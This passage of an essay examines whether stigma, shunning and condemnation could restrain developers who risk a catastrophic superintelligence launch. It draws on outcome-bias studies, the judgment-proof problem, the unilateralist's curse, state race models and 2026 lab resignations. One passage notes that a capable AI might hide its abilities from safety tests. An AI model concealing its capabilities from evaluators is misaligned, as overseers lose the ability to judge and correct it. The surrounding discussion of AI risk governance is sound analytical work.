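Social sanctions can restrain people only if others can see what they are doing. In the experiments, everyone's contribution appeared on a screen. Fraud is easier to hide. American authorities acted against only about 0.3 per cent of listed firms a year for misreporting, and nobody knows how many others misreported without being caught. There were about 40 of these cases for every 100 firms that corrected their published accounts, which gives a very rough idea of the chance of getting caught.

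Risks are hard to see, because a launch with a one in ten chance of disaster usually looks just like a safe one afterwards. People would need to know the odds to condemn it, and know them beforehand to prevent it. Dr He's critics learned about his experiment only after the twins were born.

People also have to agree that the conduct is wrong, and in each of these cases the condemnation was strongest where they agreed most. Haber's German colleagues could regard him as a patriot, and several scientists who served in his gas unit later won Nobel Prizes themselves. Physicists disagreed about whether to build the hydrogen bomb, but many agreed that Teller had betrayed Oppenheimer. Nearly all geneticists thought it was too early to implant edited embryos.

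Disapproval also restrains people only if they depend on those who disapprove. A strike-breaker had to go on living in the village, and a fraudulent firm has to go on borrowing money. Dr He needed a university and a clinic. Teller wanted other physicists' friendship, so their disapproval could make him unhappy, but it could not make him stop because the government could provide the money his laboratory needed whatever they thought.

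Finally, shunning works better when the people shunned have few other communities to join. In the voting experiment, expulsion was frightening partly because the second group was much poorer. If it had offered the same money and equally generous partners, expelled students would have lost nothing by moving there. Cinyabuguma and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Ehrhart and Keser in which people could join any group they liked. Free riders could follow cooperative people from one group to the next, and the groups sustained little cooperation.

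These conditions also affect one another. Alsobay and colleagues found, for example, that longer games improved the effects of punishment by different amounts depending on whether players could communicate. A person who expects to deal with the same people for decades has more to lose from a bad reputation, but only if they tell one another what she did. Even then, she may be able to start again somewhere else. An AI researcher whose colleagues refuse to work with her can join a rival company, and if her whole country turns against her, another government may hire her.

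## Whether a reckless developer would be condemned, and would care in time

If a reckless developer's launch goes well, she will have killed nobody and may have made everyone rich. People will condemn her afterwards only if they think it was wrong to take the risk at all. Their condemnation will restrain her only if she expects it and cares about it before she launches.

### Whether a lucky gamble is still wrong

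Suppose the taxi driver had jumped the rising bridge without asking his passengers, and had landed safely. They would get home five minutes early, but they would probably still be furious, because he had no right to risk their lives. Häggström thinks an AI company has an even stronger duty to hold back than the driver, because it endangers vastly more people and nobody can tell them the odds.

Consent is hard to get on this scale. Häggström points out that technological progress would stop if every person could veto any project that affected her. If a majority could approve a project, some people would bear its risk against their will. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Even a superintelligence that killed nobody would disrupt every kind of work, and he thinks it would be unjust to bring that about without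 a clear democratic decision.

Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that people endanger one another all the time, for example by driving to work. If that is acceptable, the argument has to be about how large the risk is, and people disagree about its size.

Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to matter, and says he would not object to a risk of 1 in 10³⁰. But a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for advanced AI. He puts his own at 2 per cent, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström replies that the risk accumulates if this limit applies to each new model separately. After 35 releases at 2 per cent each, humanity would more likely be extinct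 than alive.

Driving is also a risk that people impose on one another, under rules they can vote to change. Decker's objection therefore works well for tiny risks but does little to excuse a private company that takes a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone.

### Moral luck and outcome bias

People may agree that a gamble was wrong and still forgive it once it has succeeded. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel discussed this problem in 1976 as *moral luck*. In one of Nagel's examples, a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked kills a child who runs into the road, and he blames himself terribly. If no child had appeared, he would have been just as careless but would have had little to regret. Most people believe that nobody deserves blame for things outside their control, but they judge the two cases very differently. Nagel doubted that the problem had a solution.

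Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to work in Tahiti. Williams thought only success could justify the choice, and the painter cannot know beforehand whether he will succeed. Even if he does, he may be unable to justify the choice to the family he left. A successful developer would find it easier to justify herself to the people she endangered, because they would also share in the benefits.

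Psychologists have measured how much a decision's outcome affects people's judgement of it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. An operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. Students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, although they were given the same odds both times.

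Baron and Hershey then asked eight of the students whether they should take outcomes into account. Seven said they should not, but their ratings showed that they had. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports that outcomes also affected ratings when the experiment was repeated with 692 people.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments suggests how people might judge a developer who holds back. Students rated a man's choice between a certain $200 and an 80 per cent chance of $300, on a scale from −30 to 30. When he took the $200, they rated his choice 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, a developer who cancels her launch may look timid if a rival goes ahead and everyone becomes rich.

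Survivors would also have a valid reason to think the risk had been smaller than they feared. Suppose people think the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 50 per cent, which averages 25.5 per cent. A safe launch is more likely if the lower figure is correct, so their average estimate should fall to about 17 per cent afterwards. Careful survivors would still think the gamble was outrageous, but others might conclude that the critics had been wrong. Baron and Hershey remark that people seldom set up inquiries into policies that turn out well, so those survivors might never learn otherwise.

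Something like this may have happened after the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945. Häggström recalls that some physicists on the project had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and thought ignition very unlikely, but their report called further work "highly desirable". The atmosphere did not ignite, and physicists now know that it could not have. People still argue about whether the United States should have used the bomb, but few blame the scientists for the risk they took with the test.

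The students in these experiments were judging strangers who had never endangered them. People who had just escaped extinction might be much angrier, but also much more grateful if the launch had given them centuries of healthy life.

### Condemnation after the launch

With *p* again as the chance of catastrophe and *S* as the social cost to the developer, let *c* be the chance that survivors condemn her. Only survivors can do so, so the cost she should expect is

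(1 − *p*) × *c* × *S*

The threat of later condemnation is weakest when the launch is most dangerous. Suppose condemnation would reduce the developer's well-being by 10 units and is 50 per cent likely if people survive. Her expected loss from condemnation is then 4.5 units when the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, but only 0.5 units when it is 90 per cent.

Survivors might be more likely to condemn a larger gamble. If the chance of condemnation equals the chance of catastrophe, as in the middle column of the table, the expected penalty rises until the risk reaches 50 per cent, then falls. The last column shows the expected penalty if people condemn her before the launch instead.

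| Chance of catastrophe | Condemned afterwards, 50% likely | Condemned afterwards, as likely as the catastrophe was | Condemned beforehand, 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5 |

She can also enjoy wealth and power after the launch only if she survives, so their expected value shrinks in the same proportion. A sanction larger than the whole prize would therefore outweigh it at any level of risk. But by going ahead she also keeps her job, pleases her investors and avoids watching a rival go first, and she gets these benefits before anyone knows the outcome. If they are worth 3 units to her, and nothing else matters, the threat in the first column deters her when the risk is 10 per cent but not when it is 50 or 90 per cent. Fear of her own death ought to stop her at those higher risks, but it will have little effect if she thinks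 a rival would launch anyway.

Condemnation works better against smaller disasters. If a failed launch killed ten million people, billions of survivors could still punish the developer, and outcome bias would make them harsher.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers face a similar difficulty with people who cannot pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident costing $100,000 as if it cost $30,000, because that is the most a court can take. His main example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant, where an accident could cause billions of dollars of damage.

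Suppose an accident would cause $1 billion of damage and has a 1 per cent chance of happening. The expected damage is $10 million, but the company expects to pay only $1 million. If a safety system that would prevent the accident costs $2 million, the company saves money by doing without it. It may also build a plant it would not have built if it had to bear the full risk.

A developer who risks human extinction is an extreme case of someone who could not pay for the harm she causes. The harm would far exceed the value of everything she owns, and no court would be left to seize her assets.

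Shavell considers several remedies. The threat of prison can deter people who have little money to lose, but it too requires survivors. Shavell (2005) studies rules requiring a minimum level of assets together with compulsory insurance, which makes people pay for a risk in advance through the premium. Insurance could help with smaller AI disasters, but no insurer could pay for extinction, and nobody would be left to claim. It can also make people more careless if the insurer cannot check what they do. Safety rules that a company must meet before it starts are more promising, although regulators need to know what to require.

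People can also impose social sanctions before a launch. Engineers can refuse to work on the system, investors can withhold money, and friends can tell the developer they disapprove while she is still deciding. These sanctions affect her equally however dangerous the launch would be. The launch has not yet given anyone a reason to be grateful to her, or given her the power to silence her critics.

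These sanctions must also end if she cancels the project. If her colleagues would despise her forever just for having started it, she would gain nothing from cancelling. Her critics need to know the odds beforehand, and Häggström argues that the companies' safety tests cannot show them reliably. No finite number of tests can cover every situation, and a capable system might hide what it can do. The staff who run the tests also have to use the system before anyone knows it is safe. The developer can therefore tell her critics that they are exaggerating, and may believe it.

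### What the developer expects

A developer who admits that AI could cause extinction may still think her own launch is fairly safe. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent. If there is no catastrophe, she expects a 90 per cent chance of glory, which she values at 10 units, and a 10 per cent chance of condemnation, which she values at minus 10. Her expected gain from glory is then about 9 units and her expected loss from condemnation is about 1, so the more she cares about what people think of her, the more she wants to launch.

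She may also care more about this year than about her later reputation. If people take ten years to judge her, and she discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, a loss of 5 units at that point counts as only 1.9 today. Her colleagues' excitement and her investors' impatience affect her immediately.

The thought that someone else would do it anyway weakens a developer's sense of responsibility. Häggström quotes a 2019 remark by Altman that "technology happens because it is possible". Suppose the first launch carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, whoever makes it, and a rival is 90 per cent likely to go ahead if she does not. If she held back, the risk would fall only from 10 to 9 per cent. But the rival may reason the same way about her. Each is right that stopping alone would achieve little, even though they could prevent the launch if both stopped.

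Distrust has also increased the number of people who could launch. According to Häggström, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and then xAI distrusted OpenAI. All these founders meant to improve the outcome for humanity, but each new company added a team that might decide to launch first.

### The unilateralist's curse

Sanctions that restrain most developers can still fail, because a single launch is enough to cause the harm. Suppose ten developers could launch, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. If each has a 99 per cent chance, the figure rises to 90 per cent. But if they face the same choice every year for ten years, with a 99 per cent chance of holding back each time, the chance that nobody ever launches is only 37 per cent.

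Real developers do not decide independently. They read the same news and share many critics, so a scandal might make them all more cautious at once, which would improve the odds that none of them launches. But the developer who launches is likely to be the one who cares least about her critics, or whose friends admire what she is doing. Sanctions have to be strong enough to stop her, and their effect on a typical developer matters much less.

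Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that someone in a group can go ahead with a harmful project even if every member wants only what is best for all. Each person estimates the project's value and goes ahead if her estimate is positive, so in effect the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Suppose the true value is −1, and people's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone would wrongly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50 per cent in a group of four and 82 per cent in a group of ten.

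Their historical examples include Thomas Austin, a rich landowner who brought a dozen or so European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Condemning greed would not have stopped Austin, and it may not stop a developer who sincerely thinks she is helping. Bostrom and his co-authors propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position would make themselves less likely to act alone, for example by sharing their evidence, demanding stronger evidence of a benefit than they otherwise would, or holding a vote and accepting the result even if they disagree. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed it after scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a 1975 conference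 at Asilomar, in California.

Deciding who should vote is hard. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to carry out a project could leave out people who chose not to acquire that ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. A vote among AI companies would have this flaw, and it would also leave out nearly everyone who might die as a result.

A rule against going ahead alone would be easier to enforce through social sanctions than a rule against bad motives. Critics could see whether a developer had waited for agreement without having to guess why she wanted to launch.

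*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse does not affect every kind of agent. Bostrom and colleagues also find that people who understand their situation can largely correct for it. In one version of their model, someone who knows that three others could also act should go ahead only if she estimates the benefit at 1 or more, rather than at anything above zero. A confident developer who wants to be first may be unlikely to make that correction.

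*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the broader objection stated in its title. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a case that supports it, Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may just remember the mavericks who turned out to be right. A society can also usually recover from a bad leak or a failed invention, so the benefits of past mavericks are poor evidence for letting one person risk extinction.

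### Restraint from self-interest

Governments could also stop dangerous launches because they want to survive, even if they feel no shame. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two rival states that can either race to build superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A state that races is more likely to win, but its victory carries a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both states. A state that pauses and still wins causes no catastrophe.

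Let *C* be how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. Suppose the states are equally capable and fairly sure what it takes to succeed, and the winner takes everything. If a safe win scores 100 points, a safe loss 0, and a catastrophe −300, then *C* is 3. The formulas Roussel and his co-authors derive then give each state these expected scores.

| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
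|---|---|---|
| Pause | 50 | −19 |
| Race | 33 | −2.5 |

Each state does better by matching its rival, whether the rival pauses or races. Both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, so the obstacle to pausing is a lack of trust.

The result depends on how much the two states fear a catastrophe, measured by *C*. If *C* is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. If it is above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. For comparison, the bounded curve would put *C* at about 6 for an average American risking death for unlimited wealth.

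The result changes when one state is clearly ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. When *C* is 3, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the rival races because it has a chance to overtake. Once *C* rises above about 3.6, both pause.

Roussel and colleagues find that a pause also becomes easier if the winner's advantage is smaller. If a state that loses safely still gets 30 points, the limits for equal rivals fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Abundance could therefore encourage restraint if the losing side expected to share in it and did not fear conquest.

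In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also conclude that the problem is one of trust. They start from the usual argument for racing, that the first state with superintelligence could overpower all the others. If so, rivals have good reason to attack that state's project before it is finished. Losing control of such a powerful system would be disastrous, and whoever did control it could overthrow their own government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly questions the assumption that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war.

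A frightened state might still race to build superintelligence. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. It therefore goes ahead, even though this endangers humanity.

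Concern for its reputation probably would not stop a state from racing. A state that broke a public promise to pause would lose credibility, but Katzke and Futerman think no realistic penalty of this kind could outweigh a threat to its survival. In the game above, with *C* at 2, the disgrace of racing would have to lower a state's payoff by about 19 points, almost a fifth of the value of winning, before it would pause while its rival raced.

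They are more hopeful about inspections, which would not have to be perfect. In the game, a state facing an equal rival would have to be at least 79 per cent sure that the rival was pausing if *C* is 2, 48 per cent sure if *C* is 3, and 13 per cent sure if *C* is 6. Leaders who fear a catastrophe more therefore need less proof that their rivals are pausing.

Arms control often fails because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect less trouble with superintelligence, because a project would need enormous data centres that other countries could see, and governments could keep it separate from ordinary uses of AI. They admit that a project would be harder to detect if developers could spread the training over many sites or use much less computing power. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, also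 acknowledges that there is no sharp line between very capable AI and superintelligence. Inspectors might therefore find a large data centre and still not know whether it broke the agreement.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language version of the argument by Roussel and colleagues, concedes that problems of trust and verification could prevent a pause that both states want. It also accepts that current investment suggests the major powers still expect to gain from racing. One reader disputes that China is racing and says it mainly wants to spread cheap models through its industry. If so, American developers who hurry because of China may be giving it a reason to race.

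The model also assumes that a pause removes all the danger, but years of safety research might remove only part of it. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder with more than two states, and they note that politicians facing an election may not do what is best for their country in the long run. Their evidence that governments are becoming more worried comes largely from 2023 and 2024. It includes President Biden's order requiring companies to share safety test results, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

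If two governments agreed to pause, each could shut down a developer who did not care what anyone thought of her. They would still need a way to deal with a developer who moved to a third country.

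## Attempts to stigmatise the building of superintelligent AI

Governments have not agreed on such a pause, and some critics of the AI companies think the public could slow the work without one. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI development* (Miller, 2023) gives the fullest account of how this might happen. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, wrote it for a contest about the chance of AGI by 2043. He thought forecasters had assumed that talent and money would keep flowing into AI, and had ignored the possibility that the public would come to see the work as evil.

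### How a backlash might work

Miller's argument has four main premises:

1. People treat harmful things as evil, which helps to limit them.
2. AI will harm or disgust enough people to provoke this reaction.
3. People will condemn the researchers, companies and investors as well as the technology.
4. Their condemnation will deprive developers of talent, money and supplies, and lead to laws against the work.

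Conclusion: developers are much less likely to build AGI by 2043.

Miller expects lost jobs, sex and violence to cause most of the outrage. Lawyers and accountants who had lost their jobs to AI would have the education and free time to organise a movement. Erotic chatbots that imitated somebody's neighbour or former lover would appal religious conservatives and feminists. Terrorists might hack self-driving cars or kill people with drones.

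One critic replied that fairly ordinary AI causes these harms, but not most of the danger. An angry public might get laws against erotic chatbots and killer drones, but none against the race to build superintelligence.

Miller thinks moral disgust spreads by contact. If people came to see AI research as evil, they would also think less of the bank that lent to an AI company and the firm that rented it computers. Investors who already avoid tobacco and weapons would avoid AI too. A large corporation that owned an AI laboratory might have to sell it to protect its share price. Researchers would lose friends and spouses, and could escape the stigma by moving to computer games or cybersecurity, which also pay well.

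If building superintelligent AI were stigmatised, laws against it would follow. Miller points out that governments found it fairly easy to ban human cloning once the public was horrified by it. Stigma would also make a ban easier to enforce, because people would report a secret project as they would report human traffickers.

Miller's evidence about researchers is less encouraging than he suggests. He notes that scientists in some controversial fields, such as behaviour genetics, have put up with condemnation for decades. Those who stayed tended to be disagreeable and self-sufficient. Miller concludes that AI researchers, who are used to admiration, would be much easier to shame. But if stigma had the same effect in AI, the researchers who kept building it would be those who cared least about what others thought.

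Stigma may also develop too late. One reader of the essay feared that people would not react until AI was about to take their jobs, when they would soon lose the power to stop it.

The essay takes no position on whether a backlash would be good. Miller has since called for one, and his reason is close to the argument from abundance to restraint. Critics cannot take away developers' salaries or shares, he says, but they can take away the status of the job, and they can start without waiting for an election or a treaty. He would also let researchers redeem themselves by leaving and telling the public what they had seen.

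### Whom to blame

Miller at one point wanted to stigmatise everyone "associated with" building AGI. Another participant in that debate supported a mix of stigma, regulation and financial pressure, but only against people responsible for the work. Somebody who develops self-driving cars, or who studies AI to stop it, is loosely associated with AI but has done nothing to deserve contempt. Miller largely agreed, and said he did not object to AI built for a single task.

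Stigmatising only reckless projects is also a better deterrent. If critics despise everyone in the field, a researcher can't escape their contempt by moving from a reckless project to a harmless one. But responsibility is hard to assign inside a large company. Hardly anyone would blame a cleaner, though she helps the company too. A safety researcher is a harder case, because she may prevent an accident and also help to sell the product.

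People who agree about whom to criticise still disagree about what to call them. One of Miller's critics was willing to call the work evil, but not everyone doing it. Calling a person evil makes it harder for her to change her mind gradually, because she would first have to accept a terrible description of herself. Miller replied that safety advocates had spent a decade on polite persuasion while AI became steadily more dangerous, and that they should polarise the issue while they still had some influence.

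An OpenAI researcher who works on alignment, which means making AI systems do what their developers intend, joined one of these discussions after somebody had brought up Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust. Much of the researcher's extended family died in the Holocaust. He found the comparison abhorrent and said it made him not want to talk to the people making it. Others answered that anyone who sincerely believes this work may kill everybody will naturally think it is terribly wrong. Both may be right, since the comparison can follow from sincere beliefs and still end the conversation with the one researcher there who might have listened.

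### Whether a minority can shame a majority

Shunning hurts most when it comes from people the developer lives and works among. A participant in *Agrippa's Shortform*, an online discussion, pointed out that far fewer people work on AI safety than on making AI more capable. If safety researchers shunned capabilities researchers, the latter might stop listening and safety work might lose recruits. One of Miller's critics said that AI developers mostly mix with one another and with other technology enthusiasts, and suggested boycotting the companies' products instead. Miller doubted that hundreds of millions of people would give up Gmail or Windows.

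A few people who speak first can sometimes change what a majority is willing to say, even if stigma follows majority opinion and cannot create it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described how this happens in 1978. In a crowd of 100, each person might be willing to criticise a developer in public once enough others had done so. One person needs nobody to go first, another needs one person, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The boldest person speaks, the next one follows, and eventually all 100 join in. If the second person had needed two others instead of one, the boldest person would have remained alone. The two crowds hold almost identical opinions, so it is very hard to tell beforehand whether a warning will spread.

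### Whether shame drives out the wrong people

Shame most affects people who already have doubts. In an online exchange about whether worried researchers should leave the AI companies, one participant argued that their replacements would be slightly less competent and much less aware of the risk. If many worried people had left earlier, the companies would have disclosed less about their accidents and been less willing to support regulation.

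Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 30 of whom are seriously worried, and shame leads 20 of the worried ones to leave. The company replaces them, and one in ten of the new recruits is worried. It still has 100 researchers, but only 12 are worried.

An opponent in the same exchange replied that the choice is between what someone can do inside a company and what they can do outside it with the same effort. This participant thought Daniel Kokotajlo did more good by leaving OpenAI than he could have done by staying. Safety research can also speed up the race. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, began partly as safety work and helped make chatbots popular. The defender of staying accepted the example but concluded from it that nobody can make AI safe without working closely on the systems themselves.

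They also disagreed about how much stigma could achieve. The participant who favoured it said society had already discouraged nuclear power and encouraged renewable energy, and could do the same with AI and other technologies. The participant who defended staying objected only to driving out the researchers who care, not to regulation or public campaigns. Stigma that affects only those researchers does little to slow a company down. If it put off applicants of every kind, the company might run short of staff.

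Worried employees can also stay in their jobs and speak out. In an earlier discussion, a safety researcher at a leading company doubted that this was worthwhile, because someone who used interviews to call for a halt would probably lose permission to give them and might lose influence with colleagues. A critic answered that politicians look to these researchers for signs of danger, and are likely to conclude that things are under control if nobody inside the companies says the race should stop.

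### Why some critics prefer law

Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that stopping one person or company would not change where AI is heading. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, its owners would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would go elsewhere and other companies would buy the chips. Yudkowsky contrasts this with preventing one coal-fired power station from opening, which leaves the world slightly cooler. He argues that closing 5 per cent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death, not save 5 per cent of humanity.

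Yudkowsky therefore wants an international treaty that would gather the specialised chips for large AI systems into a limited number of supervised data centres. Governments would use conventional weapons to destroy a data centre that broke the rules, but only if diplomacy failed. He wants them to announce this plainly in advance, so that nobody misjudges the consequences and they never have to do it.

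His reasoning also applies to shunning. A campaign that shames nine developers into stopping may leave the tenth with less competition. A law also doesn't require anyone to judge who is a good person. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky told the Times that OpenAI's managers were noticeably worse than others in the industry and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but that the law should treat them all the same.

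Miller sees stigma and law as complementary. He doubts that governments could agree on global rules unless the public in both the United States and China already thought the work was wrong. This seems plausible, and it means stigma would have to achieve less. It could work without making any developer ashamed, as long as it persuaded enough voters and officials to support a law.

Both men reject violence. Miller thinks it almost always damages a cause, because activists lose their claim to be morally better than their opponents. He hopes for enough stigma to pause AI for a few decades but not enough for anyone to get hurt. A reader doubted that people could control public feeling that precisely. Miller's essay gives some reason for concern, since he imagines landlords refusing to house AI researchers and police finding them too disgusting to protect. Losing that protection would make researchers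 easier to attack, whatever the movement's leaders intended.

Yudkowsky opposes violence against AI developers for reasons beyond the loss of public sympathy. He argues that an attack on one researcher or building would leave every other project running, so it could not prevent extinction even if someone were willing to ignore morality. He compares it to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which does not work however desperate the parent is. He also cites evidence that civil movements committed to non-violence achieve their aims more often. He accepts that laws rest on force too, but people can learn what the law requires and avoid the penalty, which they cannot do with a stranger who has decided to attack them.

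### The resignations of 2026

Researchers had been leaving AI companies in protest for years before Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". By then the public resignation letter was familiar enough to mock. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* quotes one observer calling it "a distinct literary genre" and another predicting that people would forget the author within a week. The next month Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics, left OpenAI on principle over its agreement with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Her complaint had little to do with extinction.

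In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" automated AI development. The signatories included co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked for a rule that would also bind their rivals, and most of them kept working in the meantime. A movement that treated AI development as evil would have to condemn many of them.

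Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its knowledge, left Anthropic in early September. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that they were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. He also said private companies should not be making this decision alone. He was leaving the industry, and he urged other researchers not to keep their heads down just because "it's happening anyway".

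Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). Admitting the danger no longer carries much shame at a company where people can say this and keep their jobs, and continuing to build the technology does not seem to carry much either.

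David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public at the start of October. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic, he called for the kind of care taken at nuclear power stations. He wrote that OpenAI's method of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures". The failures were getting bigger as the systems became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it kept improving its safety measures.

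A few days later Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed the methods behind current AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). In the title he asks the most careful employees to leave, which is the outcome that worries people who think shame drives out the conscientious.

OpenAI had already lost many of its safety leaders. It dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024 after both leaders left, and it disbanded the team's successor in February 2026 after 16 months, according to The Next Web. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that by August the company's head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former leader of its safety teams had also left. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* also remarks on the turnover in the job. Some of these people left during reorganisations, so the departures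 should not all be counted as protests, but they came disproportionately from staff who worked on safety and ethics.

### Why Coxon's warning spread

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. A very similar one by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million, and Sharma's had about one million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that the public had changed more than the argument. In February and March 2026, polls began to show a majority against new data centres. By September, 64 per cent of Americans in one survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and other polls found at least 71 per cent against having one nearby.

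This supports the view that stigma follows public opinion, but it is weaker evidence that people condemn AI developers. In the survey that found 64 per cent against rapid building, 77 per cent were worried about higher electricity bills. People can oppose a data centre because it is noisy and expensive and still respect someone who works at OpenAI.

Lichtenberg also considers an *availability cascade*, in which people find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. If Coxon's warning spread this way, many of the people repeating it had not weighed the evidence for it. Their alarm might then fade when the news turned to other subjects, and a developer who expected this could wait until it did.

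### What developers still receive

The companies have received enormous rewards while being condemned. On 19 November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, in the largest such offering on record. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) reports that it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, and that the shares rose 17 per cent on the first day. That made the company worth roughly $1.75 trillion. Its founders and many of its employees also hold shares. Investors were competing to buy two months after Coxon's warning, although Miller had expected stigma to frighten them away.

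AI work also still carries prestige. In the same week as Coxon's resignation, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) calls this a historic breakthrough. A researcher who worked on that model could read both that she was gambling with everyone's lives and that she had helped to make history, and could choose to believe the praise over the criticism.

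Some people give up money on principle. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He said this meant he had nothing to gain from exaggerating how powerful the company's technology was. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but the sacrifice makes his sincerity easier to believe. Employees whose shares have already vested give up less money by leaving, so their departures are weaker evidence of how much they were willing to lose.

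### Whether stigma stops the work or raises its price

If people dislike doing work they think is wrong, employers may have to pay them extra to do it. The economists Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber studied this in *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), using surveys, laboratory experiments and Swiss employment records. They found that jobs people considered more immoral tended to pay more, and that people who were less troubled by acting immorally were more willing to take them.

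Suppose an AI company needs five people for a job that some consider wrong, and ten people are equally able to do it. One would do it for ordinary pay. The others want an extra $10,000, $20,000 and so on, up to $90,000. The company offers everyone an extra $40,000 and hires the five who mind least. A campaign then doubles the extra pay each person wants. The company now has to offer an extra $80,000, but it hires the same five people and does the same amount of work.

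The campaign has therefore made the work more expensive without slowing it. It has also rewarded the least scrupulous people, since those who would have done the work for ordinary pay now get an extra $80,000.

The result changes if six of the ten people refuse at any price, because the company can then fill only four of its five places. Stigma is most likely to slow AI development if the work depends on a small number of people with rare skills and many of them refuse outright.

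AI companies can afford to pay employees much more to offset the stigma. An extra $500,000 a year for each of 5,000 employees would cost $2.5 billion a year, and an offering the size of Anthropic's would raise enough to cover that for about 32 years. The companies may also depend on rare skills only temporarily. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", and companies would not have to pay extra for automated work because it is unpopular.

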